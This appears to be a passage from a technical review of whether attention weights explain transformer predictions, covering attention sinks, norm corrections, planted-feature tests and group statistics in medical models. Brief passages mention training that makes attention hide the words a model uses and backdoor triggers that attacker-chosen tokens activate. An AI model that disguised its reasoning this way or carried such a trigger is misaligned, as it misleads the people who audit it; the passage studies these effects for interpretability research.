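The change on the paraphrase task is surprisingly large. Brunner and colleagues used the task's development set, where inputs average 58 tokens and have at most 92. Effective and raw attention should be identical up to 64 tokens, so many of the maps should not have changed. Padding, the empty positions that bring short inputs up to a standard length, may explain part of the change. Sun and Marasović set a maximum length of 128, and if they included padded positions in the calculation, these would have enlarged the null space.

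Effective attention also discards information needed to predict the effect of deleting a token. Deleting the first token in the three-token example makes the softmax rescale the remaining weights. The output then changes from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.25, 0.75) with the first set of weights, but only to (0.67, 0.33) with the second, even though both sets have the same effective attention.

### Large weights on short vectors

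Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a correction that is easier to compute. They write the output of a head at position i as

yᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where f(xⱼ) is the value vector of token j after the head's output matrix has transformed it. They measure a token's contribution by the norm, or length, of the whole product, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖. If a separator has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.5, its contribution is 0.4. The word "dull", with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 4, contributes 0.8.

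BERT's heads tended to give separators short vectors when they attended to them strongly. Across 992 Wikipedia passages, Spearman's correlation between a separator's weight and the length of its vector was −0.69, compared with −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. When Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied the weights by the vectors, the special tokens and punctuation contributed little. In 2019, Clark and colleagues had found that changes to the separator's attention hardly affected BERT's predictions, and suggested that this attention is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. The short vectors explain how a large weight can have so little effect.

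Kobayashi and colleagues calculated the correlation for separators from about 35 million pairs and the correlation for other tokens from 1.9 billion. All these pairs come from the same 992 passages, so effect sizes are far more useful than p-values.

Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. A map of raw weights therefore misses most of the difference in how BERT treats common and rare words.

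Norms also improved the word alignments that Kobayashi and colleagues extracted from a German-to-English translation model. They point out that the best alignment depends on the layer. When the model has just written "a" and is about to write "student", attention goes to "ein" in the early layers and to "Schüler" in the later layers.

A norm can still be misleading because it doesn't measure direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and a long vector may have no effect on the predicted class. The two corrections also give different results for BERT's classification token. Its contribution was small when measured by its norm, but Sun and Marasović found that its effective attention was about as high as its raw attention.

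### What gradients and LIME measure in a single layer

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived exact or approximate formulas for several explanations of a simple text classifier. It has a single layer of attention, followed by a linear layer that produces the class score. For a model with one head, let sₜ be the score that token t would produce if it had all the attention, and let S = Σ αₜsₜ be the model's actual score. The gradient with respect to the vector of token t is then

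αₜ [u + (sₜ − S) w / √d]

The vectors u and w are the same for every token in the text. The term with u describes how changing a token alters its value, and the term with w describes how the change alters the token's key and therefore the attention the token receives.

The attention weight multiplies the whole expression, as it did in the gradient of Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. If all tokens have similar scores, the second term nearly vanishes and the size of the gradient is proportional to attention. The difference sₜ − S also appeared in the formula for removing a sentence from Serrano and Smith's networks.

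For long texts without repeated words, Lopardo and colleagues showed that the LIME score of a word is approximately

1.5 (αₜsₜ − αₜ′sₜ′)

where αₜ′ and sₜ′ are the weight and score of the "unknown" marker that LIME puts in the word's place. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.10 and a score of 0.2, another has a weight of 0.04 and a score of −3, and the marker's score is 0. Their LIME scores are 0.03 and −0.18. The word with less attention has six times the effect, in the opposite direction.

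Lopardo and colleagues illustrate such disagreements with the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". In a sentiment model, "popular" had the highest attention score, whether they averaged the heads or took the maximum. No other method ranked "popular" highest, though every method, including attention, gave "questionable" a high score. LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input also showed that "questionable" counted against a positive prediction.

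"Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability" concludes that gradients and LIME provide more useful insights than attention weights alone, and its formulas support this for the model it studies. They also show that most of what LIME measures is αₜsₜ, the attention weight of a word multiplied by a score for that word, so attention weights are missing only the factor sₜ. This fits the good results of attention multiplied by its gradient in the faithfulness violation test. But the model has no skip connections or feed-forward networks, and a deeper transformer has no such simple score for each word.

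### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an attention sink, a position that receives a lot of attention whatever the content. In models that generate text from left to right, the sink is often the first token. Xiao and colleagues described these sinks in 2023. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) cites earlier research showing that they persist even in sequences of random tokens, so they cannot depend on the meaning of a text.

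The softmax offers a reason for sinks to form. A head that has nothing useful to add must still distribute weights that sum to 1. If it puts most of them on a token with a value near zero, its output is also close to zero. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that this is nearly the only way for a head with a strong sink to do nothing. If the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, the output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than M, then the length of the sink's value vector is at most

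(δ + εM) / (1 − ε)

For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and M = 1, this limit is 0.17.

A sink can also have the opposite function, which Fesser and colleagues call a broadcast. The sink's value vector has normal length, and the head adds it to many tokens at once. The researchers trained small models on two artificial tasks. One required a head to switch itself off for certain tokens, and the other required it to copy one token's information to all the others. Both models had the same vertical stripe on their attention maps, but the sink's value vector was near zero in the first model and as large as other tokens' value vectors in the second.

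Both kinds of sink occur in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers. In the largest model, the sinks in early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while the sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and sent nearly the same update to every token. The sinks were on the classification token in early layers and on image patches in later ones. In a smaller model of the family, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

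Fesser and colleagues then intervened on the sinks. Setting the value of a no-op sink to zero hardly changed the final patch vectors, but removing the attention to it did, so an erasure test can greatly overstate a sink's importance. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a sink with a value of 0 and the other 0.1 on words whose average value is 5, so its output is 0.5. If an experimenter sets the sink's weight to zero and rescales the others, as Serrano and Smith did with sentences, the output rises to 5. The sink's weight affects the output only because it reduces the weight on the other words. The sink's content, which is what a reader of the attention map wants to know about, adds nothing to the output.

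Researchers still disagree about how sinks form. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token and the length of that token's vector both jump at about the second layer. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* infers that the long vector triggers the sink, though a shared cause could explain both jumps. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the extreme values in such vectors emerge abruptly in a single layer. But *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that there is no universal mechanism, because other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of the components it identifies in GPT-2.

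In vision transformers, Darcet and colleagues found patches with extremely large activations and proposed adding registers, extra tokens that contain no part of the image. According to Fesser and colleagues, registers receive most of the attention that would otherwise go to sink patches, but both no-op and broadcast sinks remain in the registers. A map of the image patches then looks cleaner because it leaves out the tokens where the sinks now are. Letting each head scale down its own output eliminated the detectable no-op sinks but led to more broadcasts.

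### The same patches in every brain scan

A concentrated pattern is harder to interpret when it covers recognisable anatomy. In *Vision transformer autoencoders captures local and non-local features in brain imaging*, Islam, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to compress each brain MRI scan into 128 numbers and reconstruct the scan from them. They used the numbers to search for genetic variants associated with brain structure. From the first layer onwards, all patches attended to the same subset, on average 18% of the brain patches. Islam and colleagues call these "spotlight" patches.

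The spotlight patches lay near deep folds, along the edges of the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled cavities), and in the cerebellum and brainstem. Islam and colleagues mapped how often each patch was a spotlight across 500 scans. The maps had correlations above 0.92 between models with different random seeds or training lengths, and about 0.75 between models with different settings. Islam and colleagues consider the patches anatomically informative because brain structure varies a lot there.

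This interpretation is plausible, but the stable locations do not confirm it. All the scans were aligned to a common template, so a given patch covers roughly the same anatomy in everyone. A preference for certain positions would also produce a stable map. The 128 numbers changed more between training runs than the locations did, and those from one run explained about 70% of the variance in those from another.

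Measurements on the trained model could help distinguish the explanations. Very short value vectors at the spotlight patches would suggest no-op sinks. If the vectors are long, one could replace the patches with those from another person's scan and check how much the reconstruction changes in the rest of the brain.

### The format of retrieved facts

Formatting can also draw attention. Many systems add retrieved facts to a language model's prompt, sometimes as knowledge-graph triples, which state a subject, a relation and an object in a fixed format. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Structural Attention Tax*, compared relevant triples, unrelated triples and neutral sentences of about the same length. In the last layer of Mistral-7B, on commonsense questions, relevant triples received 10.3% of the attention, unrelated triples 7.7% and neutral sentences about 3%. Attention to the prompt's worked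 examples fell from 22.8% without triples to 13.3% with relevant triples and 14.0% with unrelated ones.

The triples in this condition had nothing to do with the question but still received 7.7% of the attention, so a share of that size does not show that the facts were useful to the model. The amount of attention also did not distinguish triples that improved an answer from those that harmed it. Relevant triples received 10.3% in questions where adding them turned a right answer into a wrong one, and 9.6% where they corrected a wrong answer.

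Zhang and Zhang's measurements show that content affects the extra attention triples receive, although they attribute it to format alone. In LLaMA-3-8B, relevant and unrelated triples received almost the same attention in the first layer (9.6% and 9.3%), but not in layer 20 (7.5% and 2.6%). Rewriting triples as ordinary sentences with the same content reduced the attention by 17% to 29% in the one model they tested. It should have fallen by at least half if format alone accounted for the two- to threefold difference from neutral text. Format seems to explain part of the effect, and its contribution varies between layers.

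### How a sink distorts statistical tests

Many studies treat an attention pattern as more credible if it recurs across samples. A sink recurs in nearly all of them, so the most consistent patterns can be the least informative. Suppose two inputs have attention weights of (0.80, 0.12, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03) and (0.80, 0.02, 0.12, 0.03, 0.03), with the sink first. The Pearson correlation between them is 0.98, but without the sink it is −0.52 because the inputs differ in which other token receives the most attention.

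A sink can also create group differences in the rest of the map. Because the weights sum to 1, any attention the sink loses goes to other tokens. If the sink's average weight is 0.80 in class A and 0.70 in class B, the other tokens share 0.20 in class A and 0.30 in class B. A region that always receives a tenth of the remaining attention then has a weight of 0.02 in class A and 0.03 in class B. With enough samples, a group test will find significant differences in every region, although a single change in the sink caused them all. Excluding the sink and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 gives the region a weight of 0.10 in both classes.

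Permutation tests are especially sensitive. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, used one to decide where to steer a language model, which means changing its behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. Their prompts begin with a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". For each head, they test whether a token near the end of the prompt pays unusually high attention to this prefix:

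1. Add up the token's attention weights on the prefix.
2. Shuffle its weights across the eligible positions 500 times and add up the weights that land on the prefix each time.
3. Call the head significant if no more than 1% of the shuffled sums reach the observed one.

The eligible positions exclude the token itself and the first token of the prompt, which Davarmanesh and colleagues leave out as a known sink.

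Excluding the sink from the shuffle can change the test's result, as an invented example shows. A sink has a weight of 0.80, five prefix tokens have 0.02 each, and 15 other tokens share the remaining 0.10 equally. The observed sum for the prefix is 0.10. Without the sink, a shuffle reaches this sum only if all five larger weights land on the prefix, which has a probability of 1 in 15,504. When all 21 weights are shuffled, the sink lands on one of the five prefix positions with a probability of 5/21, or 0.24, and its weight alone then exceeds the observed sum. The p-value rises from 0.00006 to at least 0.24, so a head that clearly favours the prefix fails the test.

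The test must exclude the sink from the observed sum as well as the shuffled ones. If the prefix included the sink and only the observed sum counted it, that sum would be at least 0.80, which no shuffle of the other weights could reach. The head would then pass the test even if it gave no weight to the rest of the prefix.

Even with the sink removed, shuffling treats all the remaining positions as interchangeable, but a head may attend more to certain positions or formats whatever the prompt. A neutral prefix of the same length would be a useful control. False alarms from testing many heads matter less here, because Davarmanesh and colleagues rank layers by the average number of significant results and do not interpret single heads.

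### Statistical filtering of attention maps

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, use statistics to clean up attention maps from vision transformers. Their method, RFEM, modifies attention rollout. It multiplies the attention matrices across layers separately for each head, instead of averaging the heads first. In each resulting map, it sets values at least K standard deviations above the mean to 1 and all others to 0, where the user chooses K. It then adds up the maps, weighting each head by its largest value before this step. A class-specific version, RFEM-Class, first multiplies the attention weights by their gradients for the chosen class.

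The filter selects unusually large values, and a sink's weight is also unusually large. As a simplified example, suppose every row of a head's map covers 197 tokens, with a weight of 0.60 on a sink, 0.02 on a patch of the object and the rest spread evenly. The mean is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the threshold for K = 2 is about 0.09. The filter selects the sink but not the patch, although the patch has ten times the weight of a background token. The sink also raises the head's largest value, which gives this head more influence on the final map.

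Ayyar and colleagues tested the method on photographs of Mexican buildings, using deletion and insertion curves and a comparison with where people looked. The table shows averages for some of the methods. SAW is rollout with gradients but without the filter, and AttnLRP is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation with human gaze |
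|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.345 | 0.848 | 0.410 |
| RFEM | 0.323 | 0.867 | 0.450 |
| SAW | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.458 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.282 | 0.878 | 0.489 |
| AttnLRP | 0.315 | 0.552 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.414 | 0.820 | 0.388 |

RFEM beat rollout on all three measures, but not by much. The deletion areas had standard deviations of about 0.17 across images, so the difference of 0.022 corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.13. All methods explained the same images, so a paired test might still show that the difference is real. On SALICON, a set of more crowded scenes, RFEM and rollout had nearly equal deletion areas (0.323 and 0.324). Agreement with human gaze is evidence only that the explanations are plausible.

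Ayyar and colleagues compared removing the most relevant regions first with removing the least relevant first on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. AttnLRP scored highest on this comparison at 8.69, followed by RFEM-Class at 8.33 and RFEM at 8.05, while random maps scored 0.02. RFEM took 0.012 seconds per image and RFEM-Class 0.030, compared with 0.09 for AttnLRP, so the two RFEM methods are a reasonable choice when speed matters.

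For the photographs of buildings, most of the improvement in deletion area came from adding gradients to rollout, which lowered it from 0.345 to 0.296. The complete RFEM-Class method lowered it by another 0.014.

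## Tests in which the discriminative feature is known

When an attention map disagrees with gradients or an erasure test, either could be wrong. Nobody knows which words a model trained on ordinary reviews relies on, so there is no correct answer to check them against. Some researchers have therefore planted a feature in the data, confirmed that the model uses it, and checked whether attention falls on it.

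### Forcing a model to use the planted feature

A planted feature can match the labels perfectly and still play no part in the model's decisions. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical network that learns to detect cancer from X-ray images. Some images come from a general hospital and others from a cancer centre, which prints a timestamp on them. Cancer is much more common at the centre, so the network may learn to look for the timestamp. But it may learn the medical signs, and an attribution map that leaves out the timestamp would then be correct.

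Zhou and colleagues solve this problem by making the original features unreliable:

1. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise.
2. Alter each input according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image that is now positive.
3. Train a model on the altered data and measure its accuracy on altered test data.

With two classes, a model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. That limit is 80% for r = 0.8 and 50% for r = 0.5, where both new labels are equally likely. A model with a higher expected accuracy must be using the watermark. On a small test set, a model could exceed the limit by luck, since guessing gets at least 60 of 100 answers right about 3% of the time. But the probability of guessing 970 of 1,000 correctly is below 10⁻²⁴⁰.

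Zhou and colleagues also count the place where a missing watermark would be as part of the planted feature, because the absence of a watermark is evidence too, like the absence of "John" in Loncour and colleagues' sentences.

### Attention to articles in beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues tested attention on 12,000 beer reviews, using a BiLSTM much like Wiegreffe and Pinter's. They labeled the reviews at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model classified over 97% of test reviews correctly, so it must have relied almost entirely on the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

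In two further versions, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. Those in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. Zhou and colleagues trained each model 11 times, and accuracy was always above 97%. The table shows the mean attention, with standard deviations across runs in brackets. The 12.6% is 100% minus the other published shares.

| Informative articles | Their share of words | Attention to them | Attention to uninformative articles |
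|---|---|---|---|
| In the whole review | 7.9% | 10.3% (2.4) | none present |
| In the first half | 4.1% | 15.9% (25.7) | 5.9% (4.0) |
| In the second half | 3.8% | 12.0% (8.4) | 12.6% |

In the first row, the articles' share of attention exceeds their share of words by 2.4 percentage points. This is one standard deviation (d = 1.0), a large effect by the usual conventions. A t-test across the 11 runs gives t = 1.0 × √11 = 3.3 and p of about 0.008. Yet about 90% of the attention fell on words unrelated to the label, and a reader of the attention map would have been unlikely to identify the articles as the discriminative feature.

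The second row shows the danger of relying on a single training run. In the first run of that version, attention fell only on the informative articles, which would have looked like a complete success, but the pattern did not persist in later runs. A mean of 15.9% with a standard deviation of 25.7 is about what one run above 90% and ten runs near 8% would produce.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention can hardly serve as an attribution for understanding or debugging models. The result is convincing for this kind of network, but the attended positions may still have been useful to the model. In a BiLSTM, the hidden state at "beer" can record whether the word before it was "a" or "the", so the model could identify the article by attending to "beer".

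Other explanation methods also had trouble with planted features. None of five saliency methods consistently concentrated on the altered region in bird photographs with watermarks, blurring or other planted artifacts. The best, SHAP, put 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image on average. Models that first select a few words and then classify from those words alone did much better on the beer reviews, and most selected the articles almost perfectly. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers try their explanation method on a model guaranteed to use a known feature before they apply it to the real model.

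In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi and colleagues used gender-biased data to show that training can move attention away from words a model still uses.

### Planted names in a transformer

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews as positive or negative. One name appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones, and together they occurred in 0.3% of the 24,862 reviews. The reviews kept their original labels, so the model could also learn from their real content, and high accuracy would not have proved that it used the names. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore replaced the original actors' names in the test reviews. Inserting the "negative" actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and inserting the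 "positive" actor's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%.

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find out which parts of the network caused this. They ran the model on a positive review with the "negative" name, replaced the output of one component with its output for the same review with a random name, and measured how much the scores of the two labels changed. One head in the last layer had by far the largest direct effect, followed by two heads in the layer before. The last-layer head also attended more to the planted name than to random names. When they switched off the heads that pushed most strongly towards one label, the average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point.

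This transformer has attention weights that point to the planted feature and affect the output. But Eshuijs and colleagues found the important heads by intervening and only then examined their attention. Averaging all 12 heads of the last layer might have hidden the pattern, but they did not test such an average.

They also turned the result into an explanation method, head-based token attribution. It multiplies a head's attention weight on each token by the evidence for either label that the head would extract from that token, then sums the products over the most influential heads. They used Cohen's d and the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the scores separated the planted name from random names in 1,000 positive reviews. The AUROC, also called the probability of superiority, is here the chance that a planted name scores higher than a random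 one. The method's AUROCs were similar to LIME's, but its d was generally larger.

The two statistics can differ in this way because the AUROC cannot exceed 1. For bell curves, a d of 3 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98 and a d of 5 to 0.9998. The larger gap is still useful in practice because a developer who must choose a threshold from a few examples is less likely to misplace it.

A backdoor is an even stronger planted feature, a trigger that makes the model give an output chosen by an attacker. In *AtPatch* (2026), trigger tokens had an average attention weight of 0.71, and only three attacks still succeeded after the experimenters zeroed the attention to these tokens. Here attention agrees well with the model's dependence on the trigger, but a short trigger that overrides the rest of the input is probably the easiest case for an attention map.

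### Known causes in simulated data

In a simulation, the experimenter writes the rule that produces the labels and so knows which inputs matter. *Transformer Learns Optimal Variable Selection in Group-Sparse Classification* (2025) considers data in which only one group of variables determines the class. It proves that a one-layer transformer learns to concentrate its attention on that group, and simulations confirm this.

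Attention weights can be less informative in deeper networks. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to predict simulated time series in which each value depended on certain earlier values. Attention weights recovered these dependencies much more accurately in one-layer models than in deep models, where they revealed little about them. Layer-wise relevance propagation did recover the dependencies from the deep models, so those models had learned them. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results from attention to the repeated mixing of tokens across layers.

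But depth does not always have this effect. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) studied TabPFN, a 12-layer transformer that makes predictions for new tables without further training. The tables had two informative columns and up to 510 columns of random numbers. In every reported test of this kind, the two informative columns received the most attention. With 512 columns, a random ranking would put those two on top with a probability of 1 in 130,816.

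They then replaced up to 128 of the random columns with nonlinear transformations of the informative ones. The predictions remained accurate, but an informative column occasionally dropped out of the top two. The transformed columns carry class information and the model may well use them, so this need not be an error. With eight such columns, SHAP also ranked one of the original two outside the top two. The map may therefore be faithful to the model, but an analyst who read it as a list of causes would pick the wrong column.

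Attention weights can also highlight the right kind of input but misrank the individual inputs within it. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a transformer that reads a sequence of numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, ... describing an elliptic curve. The heuristic uses the numbers at prime positions, and the attention weights were higher at those positions, especially 11 and 13. But when the experimenters replaced the network's internal activations one position at a time, position 31 had the largest effect on the output, although it received almost no attention. Position 13 had the second-largest effect, and position 11 was not among the top ten.

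### Discriminative words in clinical notes

Real data contain no planted answer, but a simpler model can measure separately which words distinguish the classes. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, did this with hospital notes. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives each word w a coefficient β, its log-odds. If β is 0.7, the presence of the word multiplies the odds of the outcome by e⁰·⁷, or about 2. They then replaced the attention weights of a BiLSTM with weights computed from these coefficients:

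αₜ = exp(|β of word t|) / Σₛ exp(|β of word s|)

This is the usual softmax, applied to the absolute value of each coefficient, so a word gets the same weight whether it counts for or against the outcome. Three words with coefficients of −2, 0 and 0.5 would get weights of 0.74, 0.10 and 0.16.

In one experiment, Jain and colleagues trained the BiLSTM with ordinary attention and swapped in the log-odds weights only at test time. In another, they used the log-odds weights in both training and testing. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a patient with the outcome receives a higher score than a patient without it.

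| Prediction | Logistic regression | Learned attention | Log-odds at test time | Log-odds in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission after intensive care | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Complications of knee surgery | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Complications of hip surgery | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 25 acute conditions | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

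Training with the log-odds weights worked about as well as learning the weights. Replacing the learned weights with them at test time lowered the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.05 on four tasks and seemed to raise it on the fifth. That increase means little, because the test set contained only 48 patients with knee complications, and an AUROC of 0.80 then has a standard error of about 0.04. The losses look larger on the area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure for rare outcomes, which fell from 0.47 to 0.41 for death within a year and from 0.58 to 0.48 for the acute conditions.

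The log-odds weights often differed considerably from the learned ones, which Jain and colleagues take as another reason not to treat attention as an explanation. The experiment does not quite show that the BiLSTM works just as well when it attends to truly discriminative words. Shuffling the attention weights also left most predictions nearly unchanged, so almost any weights might have worked.

The log-odds weights may also have been nearly uniform. In a note of 3,900 words, about the average for the mortality task, a word with a coefficient of 2 gets a weight of only 0.0019 if all the others have coefficients of 0. Comparing them with uniform weights at test time would have shown whether it mattered which words got more weight.

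### Large effect sizes for the wrong feature

A feature can separate two groups strongly and still have little to do with the difference that interests the researcher. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, using internal features of language models rather than attention weights. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vectors as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers often look for a feature that is more active in one kind of text than in another and name it after the difference.

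Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 passages of step-by-step reasoning with 1,000 passages of general web text. For each feature, they took its highest activation in each passage and computed Cohen's d between the two groups. They kept the 100 features with the largest d, typically out of 16,384. The average d of these features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

Selecting the best of so many features inflates their effect sizes, but only slightly here. With 1,000 passages per group, d has a standard error of about 0.045 when there is no real difference, so the largest of 16,384 chance values should be about 0.18. The differences in activation were real, but the reasoning passages also differed from web text in vocabulary and style, which could have caused them.

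In the first falsification test, token injection, Ma and colleagues found the words that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. If a feature represents reasoning, three stray words should not activate it. Yet 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the configuration, became significantly more active. These figures include effects as small as d = 0.2 and use each feature's strongest response across several ways of inserting the words. With a threshold of d = 0.8, the range is 23% to 66%.

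For features that passed this test, a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, suggested what each one might detect and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and it counted if it raised the feature above half of its highest activation on the original reasoning passages. The second was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but changed the wording, and it counted if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features tested qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given".

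The result of zero partly reflects a strict standard, and Gemini made the final classification, so the true number may not be exactly zero. Ma and colleagues point out that reasoning could be spread over many features, which their tests of single features would miss. They suggest that single features might favour verbal cues because an opener recurs in the same form, while the reasoning after it varies from problem to problem. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the penalty that keeps most features inactive suppresses such variable content much more than a recurring cue.

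If a transformer's attention weights on a brain region differ between patients and healthy people with an effect size of d = 1.0, the difference may come from the disease or from something that accompanies it, such as the scanner a hospital uses. An experimenter could test for a scanner effect by imitating it in the healthy people's scans and checking whether attention shifts as it does in patients.

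## Comparing attention between groups of patients

Medical researchers now often support an attention map with a group test. For each person, they average the attention that a network gives to some feature, such as a brain region or a frequency band. They then test whether this average differs between patients and healthy people, and take a small p-value as a sign that the network uses a real feature of the disease. That conclusion requires that the feature carries class information and that the network's output depends on it, but the test only shows that attention differs between the classes.

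### Slow brain waves in dementia

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage EEG Microstate Fusion Framework for Dementia Screening*, trained a small network to recognise dementia from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They used recordings of 36 people with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 healthy controls, all resting with their eyes closed. They cut five minutes of each person's recording into 58 segments of 10 seconds, each overlapping the next by half.

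Jiang and colleagues filtered the recordings into frequency bands, including the slow delta band (0.5–4 Hz) and the faster alpha band (8–13 Hz). Within each band, they correlated the voltage pattern across the scalp with four typical patterns, called microstates, 256 times a second. The network that screens for dementia receives eight series of these correlations, four for alpha and four for delta. Its convolutional layers combine neighbouring moments, and an attention layer with four heads relates the resulting time points to one another. The researchers trained the network 88 times, each time holding out a different person for testing. It separated people with dementia from controls with an AUROC of 0.851.

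In one patient with severe Alzheimer's disease, attention peaked sharply during bursts in the delta series, while in one control it was smoother. To test whether the groups differed across the whole dataset, Jiang and colleagues combined the attention weights from each person's 58 segments into a single score and compared the scores with a Mann-Whitney test. Attention to the delta band was higher in the Alzheimer's patients than in the controls (p = 0.011). The researchers concluded that the screening decisions rely on "generalized slowing rather than random artifacts". Slowing is the well-known shift of EEG power towards lower frequencies in dementia.

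They give no effect size for this difference, but we can estimate one from the p-value and the group sizes. Pairing each of the 36 patients with each of the 29 controls gives 1,044 pairs. If the groups did not differ, the patient would have the higher score in about 522 pairs, with a standard deviation of 76. A two-sided p of 0.011 corresponds to 2.54 standard deviations above 522, which is about 715 pairs. The patient therefore had the higher score in roughly 68% of pairs. If the scores are normally distributed, this means a Cohen's d of about 0.7, which is a substantial difference, although the groups still overlap a lot.

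A second picture shows one patient with frontotemporal dementia, whose attention peaks coincided with bursts in a single delta series. Jiang and colleagues describe this as specific evidence for that disease. In the group test across all patients, the median attention to this series was higher in frontotemporal dementia than in Alzheimer's disease, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.130). By the same calculation as before, the patient with frontotemporal dementia would have the higher attention in about 62% of pairs. The difference may be real, and Jiang and colleagues reasonably attribute the weak result to the small number of patients, but the group test gives much less convincing evidence than the picture of one patient seemed to.

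The phrase "random artifacts" covers both chance differences from the selection of subjects and artifacts in the recordings. A small p-value makes it unlikely that the difference arose by chance, but it does not exclude an artifact that is more common in one group. For example, slow eye movements produce low-frequency signals at the front of the scalp. If patients made more of them and the cleaning of the recordings missed some, these signals could cause attention to the delta band to differ. The groups may also differ in other ways. Jiang and colleagues found no significant differences in age or sex among the three groups, but 62% of the controls were men, compared with 36% of the Alzheimer's patients.

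It is also unclear what "attention to the delta band" means in this network. The attention weights apply to moments in time, after the convolutional layers have mixed all eight series, so a weight can't be divided into a delta share and an alpha share. Jiang and colleagues describe the score only as the combined weights "assigned to the target microstate sequences". If they multiplied the weight on each moment by the value of the delta series at that moment, the score would differ between the groups whenever the series did, even if the network attended to every moment equally.

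The correlation between two scalp patterns stays the same when the signal gets stronger, so the network receives no direct measure of delta power. This further weakens the link to slowing.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the delta series carry class information. They trained separate networks on single frequency bands, and the delta network told the three groups apart about as well as the alpha network did, while accuracy in the noisy gamma band was mostly below 40%. To test whether the screening network depends on delta, an experimenter could replace a patient's four delta series with a control's and record how much the predicted probability of dementia changes.

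### Gene sets in cancer

In *End-to-End Multimodal Multiple Instance Learning for Cancer Histopathology Classification*, Shirae, Debsarkar and colleagues (2026) combined images of tumour tissue with measurements of gene activity. Their model distinguishes two grades of the brain tumour glioma (467 patients), two types of lung cancer (941) and two types of breast cancer (510). They used the public catalogues GO and KEGG to group the genes into sets that share a function, such as cell division. The model attends to these gene sets and to 64 small patches of each patient's tissue image.

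Shirae and colleagues used a Mann-Whitney test to compare the attention weights of test patients in the two classes for each gene set. They kept the gene sets with p below 0.01 after correcting for the false discovery rate. For these, they ran a second test "to confirm that these group-wise differences were not attributable to random variation". They shuffled the patients' class labels many times, without changing the model or its inputs, and recalculated the differences in attention. The shuffled labels rarely reproduced the original differences, so Shirae and colleagues concluded that the weights reflect "non-random patterns" that connect the disease labels with the inputs.

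The analysis has strengths. It counts each patient once and corrects for the number of gene sets, and Shirae and colleagues say that they do not regard attention weights as direct biological indicators. But a gene set entered the model only if its activity differed between the two classes with an adjusted p below 0.01. This left 950 GO sets for glioma, 154 for lung cancer and 77 for breast cancer, and 84, 12 and 3 KEGG sets for the same cancers. According to the selection test, every input therefore carried class information, including any that the model ignored, so a class difference in attention adds little to what the selection already showed.

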